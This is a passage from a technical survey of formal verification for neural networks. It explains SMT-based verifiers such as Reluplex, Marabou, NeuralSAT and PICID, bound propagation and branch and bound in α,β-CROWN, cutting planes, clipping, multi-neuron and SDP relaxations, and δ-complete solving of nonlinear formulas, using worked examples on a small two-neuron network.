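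The ten safety properties took much longer. Two of them require that a network never report "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead. Reluplex proved both for 42 networks, averaging about 5 minutes per network for one property and 11 for the other. One property, checked on a single network, took just over two days (180,288 seconds) and 548,496 case splits. Reluplex timed out on another single-network property, which requires that the network never advise a strong turn when the vertical separation is large. It also timed out on four of the 45 networks for a property about distant, much slower intruders.

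Some properties were false. After 11 hours, Reluplex found an input where one network's advice differed from the lookup table's, a discrepancy that simulations had also shown. Another property failed on 35 networks, but the researchers later decided that the behaviour was acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory. So a counterexample may show a mistake in the property rather than in the network.

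Running time depended heavily on the size of the input region. To test robustness around one input, Reluplex checked whether the advisory stayed the same when each input value could change by up to δ. This took 6 seconds for δ = 0.01 and about four hours for δ = 0.1.

Verifiers now have far less time for these networks. According to Ladner and colleagues, the time limits for all queries in a VNN-COMP 2026 benchmark may total at most six hours. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023) reports 186 ACAS Xu queries in the 2022 edition. If that number hasn't changed, a query gets less than two minutes on average. In the paper's tests, with 15 minutes per query, the verifier nnenum settled all 186, including the five on which Reluplex timed out. Faster hardware (a 64-core machine) partly explains this, as does the small number of inputs. A verifier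 can divide five input ranges into smaller pieces and check each piece, but the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so this doesn't help much with images.

### Marabou

Marabou began as a new implementation of Reluplex. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a version whose default procedure, DeepSoI, adds up the errors of all ReLUs and tries to reduce the total to zero, instead of repairing ReLUs one at a time. A ReLU with input h and output f has error f − max(0, h), the amount by which its output exceeds the correct value. DeepSoI uses a partly random search over a relaxation of the network. If the total reaches zero, the solution it has found also holds for the network itself.

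In the small network with y ≥ 2.5, the total error can't fall below 0.5, because f1 + f2 must be at least 2.5 while the correct values add up to at most 2. But a random search that never reaches zero doesn't prove that zero is impossible, so Marabou still needs case splits. It splits on the ReLU that seems to affect the total error most.

Marabou 2.0 also passes bounds through the layers of the network whenever the search reaches a new case, and uses the results immediately. To make splitting faster, it adds a variable a = f − h for every ReLU at the start, with a ≥ 0. It then sets the upper bound of a to 0 to switch the ReLU on, or the upper bound of f to 0 to switch it off. Neither step adds an equation, so simplex doesn't have to rebuild its table of equations, which cut the running time of the simplex engine by more than half. Marabou can also divide a query among several processors,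 either by input range or by ReLU.

Wu and colleagues compared version 2.0 with an early version on 745 queries, using one processor core for each. The new version was at least twice as fast on 428 of them and at least ten times as fast on 263. Median peak memory fell from 604 MB to 57 MB.

Like a general SMT solver, Marabou accepts linear constraints between any of its variables, including hidden neurons and several copies of a network. Researchers used this to look for infinite loops in a robot's navigation. They linked k copies of the controller, one for each time step, and required the last state to equal the first, much as bounded model checking does. Marabou found loops that gradient-based search had missed. Marabou 2.0 did not yet support clause learning, which its developers were working on.

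### NeuralSAT and learned clauses

Duong and colleagues argue that Reluplex lost much of what makes SMT solvers fast, including clause learning and restarts, because it handles most ReLU decisions inside the theory solver. Their verifier, NeuralSAT, moves these decisions back to the SAT solver. Each ReLU gets a Boolean variable that is true if the ReLU is on. The theory solver replaces the ReLUs whose state is fixed with linear functions and runs a linear program. If the linear program finds no contradiction, the theory solver computes bounds on the output that allow for both states of the remaining ReLUs.

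For the small network, let a mean that the first ReLU is on and b that the second is on. NeuralSAT starts with the clauses (a or not a) and (b or not b), which exclude nothing. With the crude bounds from above, its search for an input with y ≥ 2.5 could go like this:

1. With no guesses, the theory solver only knows that y ≤ 4. The SAT solver guesses that a is false.
2. The first ReLU now outputs 0, so y ≤ 2. This is a conflict, and the solver learns the clause (a).
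3. Unit propagation makes a true. The bound is still 4, so the SAT solver guesses that b is false.
4. The second ReLU outputs 0, so y ≤ 2 again, and the solver learns (b).
5. Both variables must now be true, which gives y = 2·x1 ≤ 2. This conflict doesn't depend on a guess, so the property holds.

Plain case splitting would have checked the same three cases. Learned clauses save work only in longer searches, as in a SAT solver.

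The theory solver also passes the SAT solver the state of every ReLU that the new bounds have determined. General SMT solvers usually avoid doing this for every variable because it takes too long, but in NeuralSAT it added only about 4% to the running time on average. In these experiments, NeuralSAT also restarted after 300 cases or 50 seconds, keeping its clauses but trying the neurons in a different order.

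To test whether restarts help, Duong and colleagues built 60 hard problems from image-recognition networks, leaving out any that the verifiers α,β-CROWN and MN-BaB could solve within 20 seconds. NeuralSAT solved 58 problems with up to three restarts and 38 without them. Restarts also reduced the median number of guesses by 9%, but they slowed NeuralSAT down on some of the easiest problems.

This is good evidence for restarts, but it doesn't show how much clause learning helped, because both versions learned clauses. Duong and colleagues argue that restarting without clauses would be little better than rerunning the verifier with a different random seed. That is plausible, but they didn't test it, and a new order of guesses might by itself account for many of the 20 extra problems. α,β-CROWN, which learned no clauses, solved all 60.

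They also point to the number of activation patterns that a clause excludes. In their largest network, with 62,464 neurons, the learned clauses had 16 literals on average, and a clause of that length rules out 2⁶²⁴⁴⁸ patterns. That is only one in 65,536 of all patterns, and most of those patterns may never occur. A verifier without clause learning excludes the same share when it closes a branch after 16 splits. A clause's usefulness depends on how often the solver reuses it, which the number of excluded patterns doesn't measure.

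The comparison with Marabou doesn't settle the question either. NeuralSAT and the 2021 version of Marabou each resolved 184 queries on ACAS Xu. Marabou didn't run on the larger image networks, while NeuralSAT could compute its bounds on a graphics processor. NeuralSAT has remained competitive, placing second in VNN-COMP 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and fourth in 2026.

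### Shorter clauses from proofs

As in any SMT solver, shorter clauses exclude more patterns. Suppose a solver working on the small network guesses that a is true and then that b is false. The theory solver finds a contradiction with y ≥ 2.5. The simplest explanation lists both guesses and gives the clause (not a or b). But the contradiction depends only on f1 ≤ 2, which always holds, and f2 = 0, which follows from the second guess. The shorter clause (b) is therefore also correct and excludes twice as many patterns.

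*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) automates this step. It combines Marabou as the theory solver with CaDiCaL, a modern SAT solver. When a linear program has no solution, simplex can provide a list of multipliers as proof. Multiplying each equation by its multiplier and adding the results gives a single equation that no values within the bounds can satisfy. PICID checks which bounds this equation depends on. If a bound comes from a guess, PICID adds the guess's negation to the clause. If a bound comes from an earlier deduction, PICID analyses the proof of that deduction in the same way. The clause leaves out guesses that were not used to derive the contradiction.

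*PICID* appears to be the first work to derive conflict clauses from such proofs. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025), an earlier paper on the technique, reports several verifiers with clause learning but none known to use proofs for it. Isac and colleagues report that PICID clearly outperforms both a proof-producing version of Marabou and an SMT solver that writes proofs in the same format. This is a strong result for verifiers that must produce detailed proofs, but many of the fastest verifiers don't produce them.

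Clauses can also be reused across queries. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) proves that a clause learned for one query stays valid for any narrower one, because if no input in a region both produces a certain combination of ReLU states and violates the property, then no input in a smaller region within it does either. This could have helped in the ACAS Xu robustness tests. At one input, Reluplex found counterexamples for the three largest values of δ and proved robustness for the two smallest. Clauses from the first three searches would have remained valid in the last two, but Reluplex had to start each search from scratch.

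### What remains of SMT, and where the time goes

NeuralSAT and PICID still divide the work between a SAT solver and a theory solver, and they use learned clauses to carry information from one case to another. Isac and colleagues point out that most other neural network verifiers either mix the two kinds of reasoning completely or pass very little information between them.

But the SAT solver starts with much less information than it does on a circuit. A circuit's formula contains many short clauses, and a single guess can set off a long chain of unit propagation. NeuralSAT's initial clauses exclude nothing, so all useful Boolean information must come from the theory solver, whose checks are slow. In the two-day ACAS Xu run, Reluplex took about a third of a second per case split, on a network with only 300 ReLUs. A SAT solver can typically make thousands of guesses in that time. A clause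 can therefore be worth keeping even if it rarely applies, since using it takes almost no time and may avoid a slow check.

Verifiers also spend time choosing which neuron to split, because a poor early choice slows the rest of the search. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that simulates splits before choosing one. In Marabou, the method selects ten candidate neurons, simulates a split on each, and then simulates a second split in both of the resulting cases. It prefers neurons that settle many others in both cases. A split that settles five neurons on each side scores about 2.3, while one that settles nine on one side and one on the other scores about 0.8. If a neuron is on in both simulated cases, it must be on whichever case holds, so Marabou can fix it for the rest of the current branch.

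With ten candidates, a single decision requires 60 rounds of bound propagation, so Davis and colleagues recommend using the method only near the top of the search tree and a faster rule for later decisions. In their tests on Marabou and α,β-CROWN, the better choices saved more time than the method added, and the verifiers solved up to 57% more queries.

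## How do bound propagation and branch and bound work?

Bound propagation computes guaranteed limits on a network's output without solving a linear program. It checks each case much faster than Reluplex does, but less precisely. If the limits are too loose to show whether the property holds, branch and bound splits the problem into cases and computes new limits for each one. α,β-CROWN, which came first in VNN-COMP 2025 and 2026, works this way.

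### Bounds for the small network

The small network from the SMT examples has inputs x1 and x2 between −1 and 1, with h1 = x1 + x2, h2 = x1 − x2 and y = max(0, h1) + max(0, h2). The property is y ≤ 2.5, and the true maximum of y is 2.

The simplest method, interval arithmetic, tracks the lowest and highest value of each quantity. It puts h1 and h2 between −2 and 2 but ignores that both depend on the same inputs, so it gives the crude limit y ≤ 4 from before.

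Linear bounds preserve some of this dependence. Between −2 and 2, the ReLU never exceeds the straight line joining its endpoints, 0.5h + 1. Using this line for both neurons gives

y ≤ (0.5·h1 + 1) + (0.5·h2 + 1) = x1 + 2 ≤ 3

The x2 terms cancel, which lowers the limit from 4 to 3. That is still too high, so the verifier splits on h1, and then on h2 where necessary:

| Case | Upper bound on y | Largest value in the box |
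|---|---|---|
| No split | x1 + 2 | 3 |
| h1 ≤ 0 | 0.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 + 1 | 2 |
| h1 ≥ 0 | 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1 | 3 |
| h1 ≥ 0 and h2 ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 | 2 |
| h1 ≥ 0 and h2 ≥ 0 | 2·x1 | 2 |

The case h1 ≤ 0 closes at once. The case h1 ≥ 0 needs one more split, so three closed cases prove the property.

### The backward pass

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GEAR*, set out the general procedure, which they also apply to optimisation problems outside neural networks. To find an upper bound on the output of a ReLU network, the verifier does the following:

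1. It writes the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's ReLU outputs.
2. It replaces each ReLU with a line. If the ReLU's coefficient is positive, it uses a line above the ReLU, and if the coefficient is negative, a line below.
3. It replaces each ReLU's input with the weighted sum that produces it, which is exact, and collects the terms.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until only the network's inputs remain.
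5. It sets each input to its upper limit if the coefficient is positive and to its lower limit otherwise.

A lower bound works the same way with the lines swapped. The choice of line also depends on whether the network adds or subtracts each ReLU. For the output max(0, h1) − max(0, h2), an upper bound needs a line below the second ReLU, because subtracting too much could push the result below the true value.

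For an unstable neuron whose input h lies between l and u, the upper line is u(h − l)/(u − l), and the lower line is αh for any α from 0 to 1. The verifier therefore needs l and u for every neuron. It finds them by running the same procedure with each neuron in turn as the output, starting in the first layer. If these intermediate bounds are loose, the lines in later layers are loose too.

Each step of the backward pass multiplies arrays. All cases share the network's weights and differ only in their limits and lines, so a graphics processor (GPU) can stack the coefficients of thousands of cases and process them together. The simplex method is harder to run this way because each pivot depends on the one before, and different cases need different pivots.

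The difference in speed can be very large. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on a related task, tightening neuron bounds with extra linear constraints. Its GPU procedure took 0.0028 seconds per round, while the commercial solver Gurobi took 2.47 seconds, even with its simplex method stopped after ten iterations. Both had a mean error below 0.001.

### Optimised slopes and multipliers

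The original CROWN algorithm sets the slope α of each lower line to 0 or 1 by a fixed rule. α-CROWN adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to get the best bound on the output. Suppose we want to prove that y is never less than x1 in the small network. The lower lines give

y − x1 ≥ α1·h1 + α2·h2 − x1

If each slope is 0 or 1, the right-hand side has a minimum of −1 for all four combinations, so the proof fails. With both slopes at 0.5, the right-hand side is exactly 0, which proves the property without a split. Any slopes between 0 and 1 give a valid bound, so the verifier can stop optimising at any time and remain sound.

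β-CROWN makes better use of the splits. In the case h1 ≤ 0, suppose we want the largest value of y + x2. The first ReLU is off, so

y + x2 ≤ 0.5·h2 + 1 + x2 = 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1

Over the whole box this reaches 2, at x1 = x2 = 1. But h1 is 2 at this point, so the point doesn't belong to the case h1 ≤ 0. To take the condition into account, the verifier subtracts β·h1 from the right-hand side, with β ≥ 0. Since h1 is never positive in this case, the subtraction can only raise the right-hand side, and the bound remains valid:

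y + x2 ≤ (0.5 − β)·(x1 + x2) + 1

With β = 0.5 the limit is 1, the exact maximum for this case. β-CROWN gives every split its own multiplier and optimises the multipliers by gradient ascent as well. This has much the same effect as adding the split conditions to a linear program, but the computation still runs in batches on a GPU.

### Splitting inputs or neurons

Instead of splitting on neurons, a verifier can divide the input box. Halving the range of x1 twice is enough for the small network. For x1 ≤ 0, the bound x1 + 2 gives y ≤ 2, and for x1 between 0 and 0.5 it gives y ≤ 2.5. For x1 between 0.5 and 1, both h1 and h2 lie between −0.5 and 2. The upper line becomes 0.8h + 0.4, and

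y ≤ 0.8·(h1 + h2) + 0.8 = 1.6·x1 + 0.8 ≤ 2.4

Both methods need three cases here. Input splitting is limited to networks with few inputs, and it can also fail to prove bounds that are exactly tight. No number of input splits can prove y ≤ 2 for this network, because the first ReLU is unstable in every box that includes the corner x1 = 1, x2 = −1, however small the box, and its upper line always leaves a small excess there. Neuron splitting proves y ≤ 2 with the same three cases as before.

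Splitting never turns a smooth function such as the sigmoid into a linear one, but the narrower ranges allow a closer linear fit. For example, the line joining the endpoints of z² between −1 and 1 is the constant 1, which is too high by 1 at z = 0. After a split at 0, the line for each half is too high by at most 0.25. GenBaB, the part of α,β-CROWN that handles general non-linear functions, can split a neuron's range at any point s into the cases z ≤ s and z ≥ s.

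The order of the splits also matters. BaBSR, a widely used heuristic, scores each unstable neuron by estimating how much splitting it would improve the bound. Filtered Smart Branching, α,β-CROWN's usual method, uses these scores to shortlist neurons, then simulates a split on each one and computes the resulting bounds. The lookahead method of Davis and colleagues also simulates a second split.

Lookahead's 57% increase in solved queries comes from a single benchmark, on which Marabou solved 47 of 235 queries with lookahead and 30 with BaBSR. α,β-CROWN already had a stronger heuristic, and lookahead mostly made it faster. On proofs that needed branch and bound, it was 15% to 24% faster on average, depending on the network, and it solved two more queries across six networks. The extra simulation helps only on hard problems. In Marabou, it cut the solving time for one hard query from 538 seconds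 to 66 but raised the time for an easy one from 0.2 seconds to 2.5.

### Cutting planes

Bound propagation can also use cutting planes, which are linear inequalities that every solution of the exact problem satisfies but some solutions of the relaxation violate. GCP-CROWN incorporates general cutting planes into the bounds, using multipliers similar to β. These cutting planes can come from a mixed-integer solver, for instance.

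BICCOS derives its cuts from cases that the verifier has already closed. Let z1 and z2 be 1 if the corresponding ReLU is on and 0 if it is off. If the verifier has shown that no counterexample has the first ReLU on and the second off, then every counterexample satisfies

z1 ≤ z2

This inequality expresses the clause (not a or b) from the SMT examples. A SAT solver can use the clause for propagation only after fixing one of the two variables. The inequality also excludes fractional values in the relaxation, such as z1 = 0.8 with z2 = 0.3, so it can improve a bound before the verifier splits on either neuron. BICCOS therefore adds a numerical counterpart of clause learning to α,β-CROWN.

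### Clipping

Most verifiers compute intermediate bounds once, before the first split, and then improve only the bound on the output. Recomputing the intermediate bounds after each split takes too long. Zhou and colleagues report that it takes 10 seconds per case for one network with three hidden layers and 800 to 1,600 unstable neurons. Their method, Clip-and-Verify, shrinks the input region using linear bounds that the verifier has already computed, then re-evaluates the stored bounds over the smaller region. This takes 0.3 seconds on the same network.

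In the small network, the first bound, y ≤ x1 + 2, already proves the property wherever x1 ≤ 0.5. A counterexample would need x1 between 0.5 and 1, so the verifier can discard the rest of the box. Over the remaining box, y is at most 2.4, as in the input-splitting example, so the verifier proves the property without a split.

Zhou and colleagues describe two forms of clipping. Relaxed clipping finds the smallest box that contains all the remaining inputs. For a single linear constraint, it uses a formula to compute each input's new limit, with the other inputs set to the values that make the constraint easiest to satisfy. Complete clipping bounds a neuron using the constraint itself instead of a box. For example, under the split condition x1 + x2 ≤ 0, relaxed clipping doesn't shrink the box, since x1 and x2 can each still reach −1 and 1, but complete clipping lowers the upper limit on 0.5·x1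 + 0.5·x2 + 1 from 2 to 1, as in the β example.

Complete clipping finds the best multiplier, β, for one constraint without gradient steps. The bound is a piecewise linear function of β, and its slope changes only where some input's coefficient becomes zero. The best β is at one of these points or at 0, so the verifier only has to sort the points and find where the bound stops improving. With several constraints, it optimises one multiplier at a time.

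Zhou and colleagues tested clipping with input splitting on three VNN-COMP benchmarks: acasxu, lsnc (neural controllers with stability conditions) and nn4sys (networks used in computer systems). The table gives the number of cases and the total time for proven properties. The relaxed clipping results are for the version that clips after each split.

| Benchmark | Cases without clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
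|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | 142.3 million | 66.4 million, 98 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
| acasxu | 7.2 million | 2.6 million, 150 s | 1.5 million, 169 s |
| nn4sys | 4.4 million | 2.3 million, 1,166 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

Complete clipping reduced the number of cases by 96% on lsnc. On nn4sys it left slightly fewer cases than relaxed clipping but took more than twice as long, so the number of cases alone is a poor measure of speed.

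Clipping helped most clearly on harder control problems. For a model of a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) moving in two dimensions, α,β-CROWN without clipping did not finish within the three-day limit. It completed the proof in 58 hours with relaxed clipping and in 22 hours with complete clipping. On a version with a larger region, only complete clipping succeeded, which took 29 hours and about 1.5 billion cases.

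On image networks, where the verifier splits neurons, clipping and BICCOS each helped, and using both worked best. The last column gives an upper limit on the number of properties that any verifier could prove:

| Benchmark | β-CROWN | With BICCOS | With clipping | With both | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 | 20 | 25 | 22 | 27 | 29 |
| cifar10-resnet | 60 | 63 | 63 | 64 | 72 |
| cifar100-2024 | 119 | 121 | 126 | 131 | 168 |
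| tinyimagenet-2024 | 135 | 138 | 140 | 144 | 157 |

In total, β-CROWN alone left up to 92 provable properties unproven, and the two additions reduced this to 60. Clipping also works on networks without ReLUs. On a small vision transformer with about 76,000 parameters, it raised the share of proven properties from 59% to 61% and halved the average time.

### The limit on single-neuron relaxations

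Before any split, no choice of slopes can bring the small network's upper limit below 3. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, both h1 and h2 equal 1, so each ReLU outputs 1. The upper line allows 1.5 for each, which adds up to 3. This line is the tightest upper bound that treats one ReLU at a time over this range. A linear program with the same lines can't bring the limit below 3 either. In 2019, Hadi Salman and colleagues called this kind of limitation the convex relaxation barrier.

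A multi-neuron relaxation can, because it describes what several ReLUs can do together. Let f1 and f2 be the two ReLU outputs. The two separate lines imply

f1 + f2 ≤ 0.5·(h1 + h2) + 2

We can check whether a smaller constant works by computing f1 + f2 − 0.5·(h1 + h2) for each activation pattern. It equals x1 if both ReLUs are on, x2 if only the first is on, −x2 if only the second is on, and −x1 if both are off. None of these can exceed 1, so the constant can be 1 instead of 2. The joint bound is then y ≤ x1 + 1 ≤ 2, which proves the property without splitting the search.

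This calculation also considered four cases, but only to find one constant, and the resulting inequality applies everywhere in the search. However, a network has a huge number of possible groups of neurons, and each group allows several inequalities. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026), a group of two neurons has four sign combinations to consider, a group of three has 20 and a group of four has 72.

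Shmuel and Katz therefore compute joint bounds for only two or three neurons at a time, chosen with a modified branching heuristic. They added the method to Marabou, which uses it to compute bounds before the first split. They then ran 344 robustness queries on small handwritten-digit networks, allowing almost four hours per query. Marabou solved 301 queries with the new method and 202 with its usual single-neuron bounds. With joint bounds for nearly all neurons, it solved only 94 because computing them took too long.

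Much of the improvement came from one network with eight layers of 100 neurons, where the number of solved queries rose from 33 to 98. Many easy queries took longer. Computing joint bounds everywhere still worked better on one other network, which included multiplication and softmax, solving all 36 queries compared with 29 for the selective method. The experiments compare only versions of Marabou, so they don't show whether α,β-CROWN, which already uses cutting planes, would benefit as much.

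### Round input regions

So far, every input region has been a box, where each input varies independently. Many robustness questions instead limit the straight-line distance between the original image and the changed version, which makes the region a ball. Standard bound propagation constructs its lines for a box that encloses the ball, and in n dimensions the corners of this box are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface.

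Suppose 100 ReLUs receive the inputs x1 to x100 directly, these inputs lie in a ball of radius 1 around zero, and we want an upper bound on the sum of the ReLUs' outputs. Each input is between −1 and 1, so each ReLU's upper line is 0.5x + 0.5, and the constants add up to 50. But max(0, x) − 0.5x equals half the absolute value of x, and the absolute values in this ball add up to at most √100 = 10, so a single constant of 5 can replace the 50. This lowers the bound on the sum over the ball from 55 to 10, which is the exact maximum.

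*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives a bound of this kind for general networks from semidefinite programming, a form of optimisation that can represent relationships between pairs of neurons. Existing semidefinite methods use a matrix with an entry for every pair, and their running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of neurons. Chiu and colleagues consider them impractical above about 10,000 neurons. SDP-CROWN adds only one parameter per layer to ordinary bound propagation.

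SDP-CROWN was tested on an image network with 2.47 million parameters and about 65,000 neurons. α-CROWN proved robustness for 2.5% of the images, β-CROWN for 5% and BICCOS for 6%, taking up to 289 seconds per image. SDP-CROWN proved it for 63.5%, in 73 seconds per image. A very simple method, which multiplies the maximum factors by which each layer can stretch a distance, reached 47.5%. Cuts and splits therefore achieved little when the underlying relaxation didn't suit the shape of the input region. This problem doesn't arise for box-shaped regions, so we can infer little from this result about the benchmarks in the earlier tables.

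### Exact encodings and bounds from both sides

Some verifiers spend more time on each bound and encode part of the network exactly. The encoding by Xu and colleagues saves binary variables only in the last layer, so their verifier, LayerABS, treats each layer in turn as if it were the last. It computes tight bounds for that layer and passes them forward, which can fix many later neurons as on or off before the verifier has to encode them. Xu and colleagues report that LayerABS reduced verification time by up to 66.7% compared with β-CROWN, and timeout rates by up to 40%.

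The verifier in *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) computes both a lower and an upper bound on the smallest safety margin. In the small network, we can define the safety margin as 2.5 − y, which must never be negative. The bound y ≤ 3 means that the smallest margin is at least −0.5. The input (1, 0) gives y = 2, so the smallest margin is at most 0.5. Splitting raises the lower bound to 0.5, which proves that the property holds and that the smallest margin is exactly 0.5.

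E-Globe gets its lower limits from β-CROWN and its upper limits from a nonlinear optimiser. For the optimiser, it writes each unstable ReLU's input as p − q and its output as p, where p and q are non-negative and their product is zero. This describes the ReLU exactly, so every solution corresponds to a real input of the network, up to a small numerical tolerance. The optimiser searches locally, so it may miss the worst input, in which case its upper limit is valid but loose.

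Li and colleagues also use the worst input found to help guide the search, favouring splits that agree with its activation pattern because the true minimum may be nearby. After each split, the optimiser starts from the previous solution, which they report can make it up to ten times as fast. Their upper limits were tighter than those from projected gradient descent, a standard attack that repeatedly adjusts the input along the gradient. They class E-Globe as incomplete, although it settled nearly all of their test queries.

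### Zonotopes and star sets

Bound propagation works backwards from one output at a time. Other verifiers move a set of inputs forwards through the network and check whether the resulting set overlaps the unsafe region. A zonotope describes such a set as a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own number between −1 and 1. For the small network, we can write x1 = e1 and x2 = e2, where e1 and e2 are these numbers. The linear layer then gives h1 = e1 + e2 and h2 = e1 − e2 exactly, so the zonotope keeps the dependence between h1 and h2 that intervals lose.

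An unstable ReLU doesn't map a zonotope to another zonotope. The verifier encloses the result in a slightly larger one by adding a new number for the error. Here each ReLU output becomes 0.5h + 0.5 plus an error of at most 0.5, and

y = e1 + 1 + 0.5·e3 + 0.5·e4

This lies between −1 and 3. The upper limit is the same as with linear bounds, but the lower limit is worse than the 0 that interval arithmetic gives, because the two edges of a zonotope around a ReLU must be parallel.

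A star set also allows linear constraints on the numbers e1, e2 and so on, so it can represent each side of a ReLU split exactly. For example, the case h1 ≥ 0 is the same set with the added constraint e1 + e2 ≥ 0. Splitting on both ReLUs gives four star sets, one for each activation pattern, and the largest output across them is exactly 2. But finding the limits of a star set generally requires solving a linear program, while finding a zonotope's limits only requires adding up absolute values. Verifiers can also enclose the ReLU outputs in a single star set without splitting, which is less exact but keeps the number of sets from growing.

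## How can one engine handle logic and nonlinear real functions together?

Most of the verifiers described so far combine yes-or-no choices, such as whether a ReLU is on, with linear arithmetic. A realistic question about the braking system combines the controller's switches between modes with nonlinear functions. The stopping distance grows with the square of the speed, and the detector may use sigmoids, which contain the exponential function. The functions in such a question determine whether any engine can settle it exactly.

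### What can be decided exactly

Alfred Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide every statement built from polynomial equations and inequalities over the reals. The best-known method in use, cylindrical algebraic decomposition, divides space into cells where no polynomial changes sign, so testing one point per cell is enough. For the polynomial x² + y² − 1, which is zero on the unit circle, the method first finds the x values where vertical lines start and stop meeting the circle, −1 and 1. These two points and the three intervals around them split the x-axis into five parts. The method then stacks cells over each part according to whether points lie below, on, inside or above the circle, which gives 1 + 3 + 5 + 3 + 1 = 13 cells.

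In the worst case, the running time is doubly exponential in the number of variables, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially. Eliminating a variable creates new polynomials and can roughly square their number, so ten polynomials could become 10¹⁶ after four eliminations.

Adding the sine function makes the problem undecidable. The equation sin(πx) = 0 holds exactly when x is an integer, so a formula with sines can express any question about polynomial equations over the integers, and no algorithm can answer all of those. This argument works only if variables have an unlimited range, because a bounded interval contains only finitely many integers.

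Nobody knows whether the exponential function has the same effect. Tarski's question about it has been open since the 1950s. Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, prove that verifying networks built from ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a function called NLReLU is equivalent to this question, so an algorithm for either problem would give an algorithm for the other. It may seem odd that networks are this expressive, since they only multiply by fixed weights. But NLReLU is ln(max(0, x) + 1), and logarithms turn products into sums. For numbers a, b and c that are at least 1, ab = c holds exactly when

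NLReLU(a − 1) + NLReLU(b − 1) = NLReLU(c − 1)

The theorem covers networks that may mix all four functions, so networks with only sigmoids could be easier to verify. *Verisig* (2018) shows that verifying sigmoid-only networks is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproven statement in number theory, is true. It also proves decidability for those with one hidden layer under mild assumptions about the weights.

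If a network's largest output over a bounded input region is below the limit by any margin, a verifier can prove it by splitting the region finely enough. If some input produces an output above the limit, a fine enough search will find such an input. In practice, both methods can fail only when the largest output exactly equals the limit.

### Allowing a small error

Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, avoid ties by changing the question. They rewrite the formula so that every numerical condition has the form f(x) = 0, and choose a small positive number δ. The δ-weakening of the formula replaces each condition with |f(x)| ≤ δ. A δ-complete solver returns one of two answers:

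- "unsat" means that the original formula has no solution.
- "δ-sat" means that the weakened formula has a solution.

If both are true, the solver may return either.

Suppose we ask whether some x between −1 and 1 satisfies eˣ = x + 0.99. The difference eˣ − x is never less than 1, so no such x exists, but the two sides come within 0.01 of each other at x = 0. Interval constraint propagation, the numerical method in many of these solvers, narrows the range of x by rearranging the equation. The form x = eˣ − 0.99 raises the lower limit, and x = ln(x + 0.99) reduces the upper one:

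| Round | Lower limit of x | Upper limit of x |
|---|---|---|
| Start | −1 | 1 |
| 1 | −0.622 | 0.688 |
| 4 | −0.288 | 0.337 |
| 20 | 0.008 | 0.012 |
| 21 | 0.018 | 0.002 |

After 21 rounds the lower limit exceeds the upper limit, which proves that the equation has no solution. With δ = 0.001 the solver has to run all 21 rounds, because the weakened formula has no solution either. With δ = 0.1 it may stop after four rounds and answer "δ-sat", since the two sides differ by less than 0.1 everywhere in the remaining interval. If we change 0.99 to 1, x = 0 becomes a solution. The limits then approach 0 from both sides without crossing, and the answer is "δ-sat" for every δ.

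Gao and colleagues prove that a δ-complete algorithm exists for formulas built from any functions that a computer can evaluate to any desired accuracy, as long as every variable has a bounded range. These functions include sine, the exponential function and the solutions of well-behaved differential equations. The algorithm in their proof places a grid over the variables' ranges, fine enough that every function changes by less than δ/4 between any point and a neighbouring grid point, and evaluates the formula at every grid point. The problem is NP-complete, like SAT, for formulas with exponential and trigonometric functions, and PSPACE-complete, which is probably harder, for formulas with differential equations.

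The solver dReal works like other SMT solvers but uses interval constraint propagation as its theory solver, splitting a variable's range in two when it can't narrow the ranges further (Bryce, Bogomolov and colleagues, 2016, *Instrumenting an SMT Solver to Solve Hybrid Network Reachability Problems*).

Bryce and colleagues found that dReal could waste much of its time on the logical part. It might choose first and last modes of a switching system that no sequence of switches connects, and keep assigning other variables before detecting the conflict. Their extension, HNSolve, searches the graph of modes first, ignoring the continuous variables, and turns each dead end into a conflict clause. They report that these clauses were critical for longer sequences of switches.

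A "δ-sat" result is not a counterexample, so an engineer who gets one has to look for a real violation nearby or repeat the run with a smaller δ, which takes longer. Gao and colleagues argue that the result is still useful in bounded model checking, because a system that would become unsafe after a tiny perturbation can hardly be called safe.

That argument works well if δ corresponds to a disturbance that could really happen. But δ applies to the equations as the engineer wrote them. For the distance to an obstacle, δ = 0.001 is a millimetre if the equations use metres and a metre if they use kilometres. In a network, a perturbation of 0.001 in one neuron's equation becomes 0.1 after multiplication by a weight of 100. An "unsat" answer doesn't have this problem, since it always refers to the original formula.

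### Learning from convex conflicts

Some nonlinear conditions are much easier to check than others. A condition is convex if, whenever two points satisfy it, so does every point on the straight line between them. Optimisation programs can efficiently check whether many convex conditions hold together. *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* (2014) pairs such a program with a SAT solver to work out which of a system's sensors an attacker controls. Yasser Shoukry and colleagues later generalised the approach as satisfiability modulo convex programming.

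Suppose sensors A, B and C report a car's position in metres as (0, 0), (1, 0) and (4, 0). An honest sensor is off by at most 1 metre, so the car lies in a disc of that radius around each honest report. An attacker controls at most one sensor. Let a, b and c mean that the attacker controls A, B and C, respectively.

1. The SAT solver proposes that all three sensors are honest. The convex solver finds that the discs around A and C don't overlap, and the SAT solver learns the clause (a or c).
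2. The SAT solver proposes that a is true. The discs around B and C don't overlap either, so it learns (b or c).
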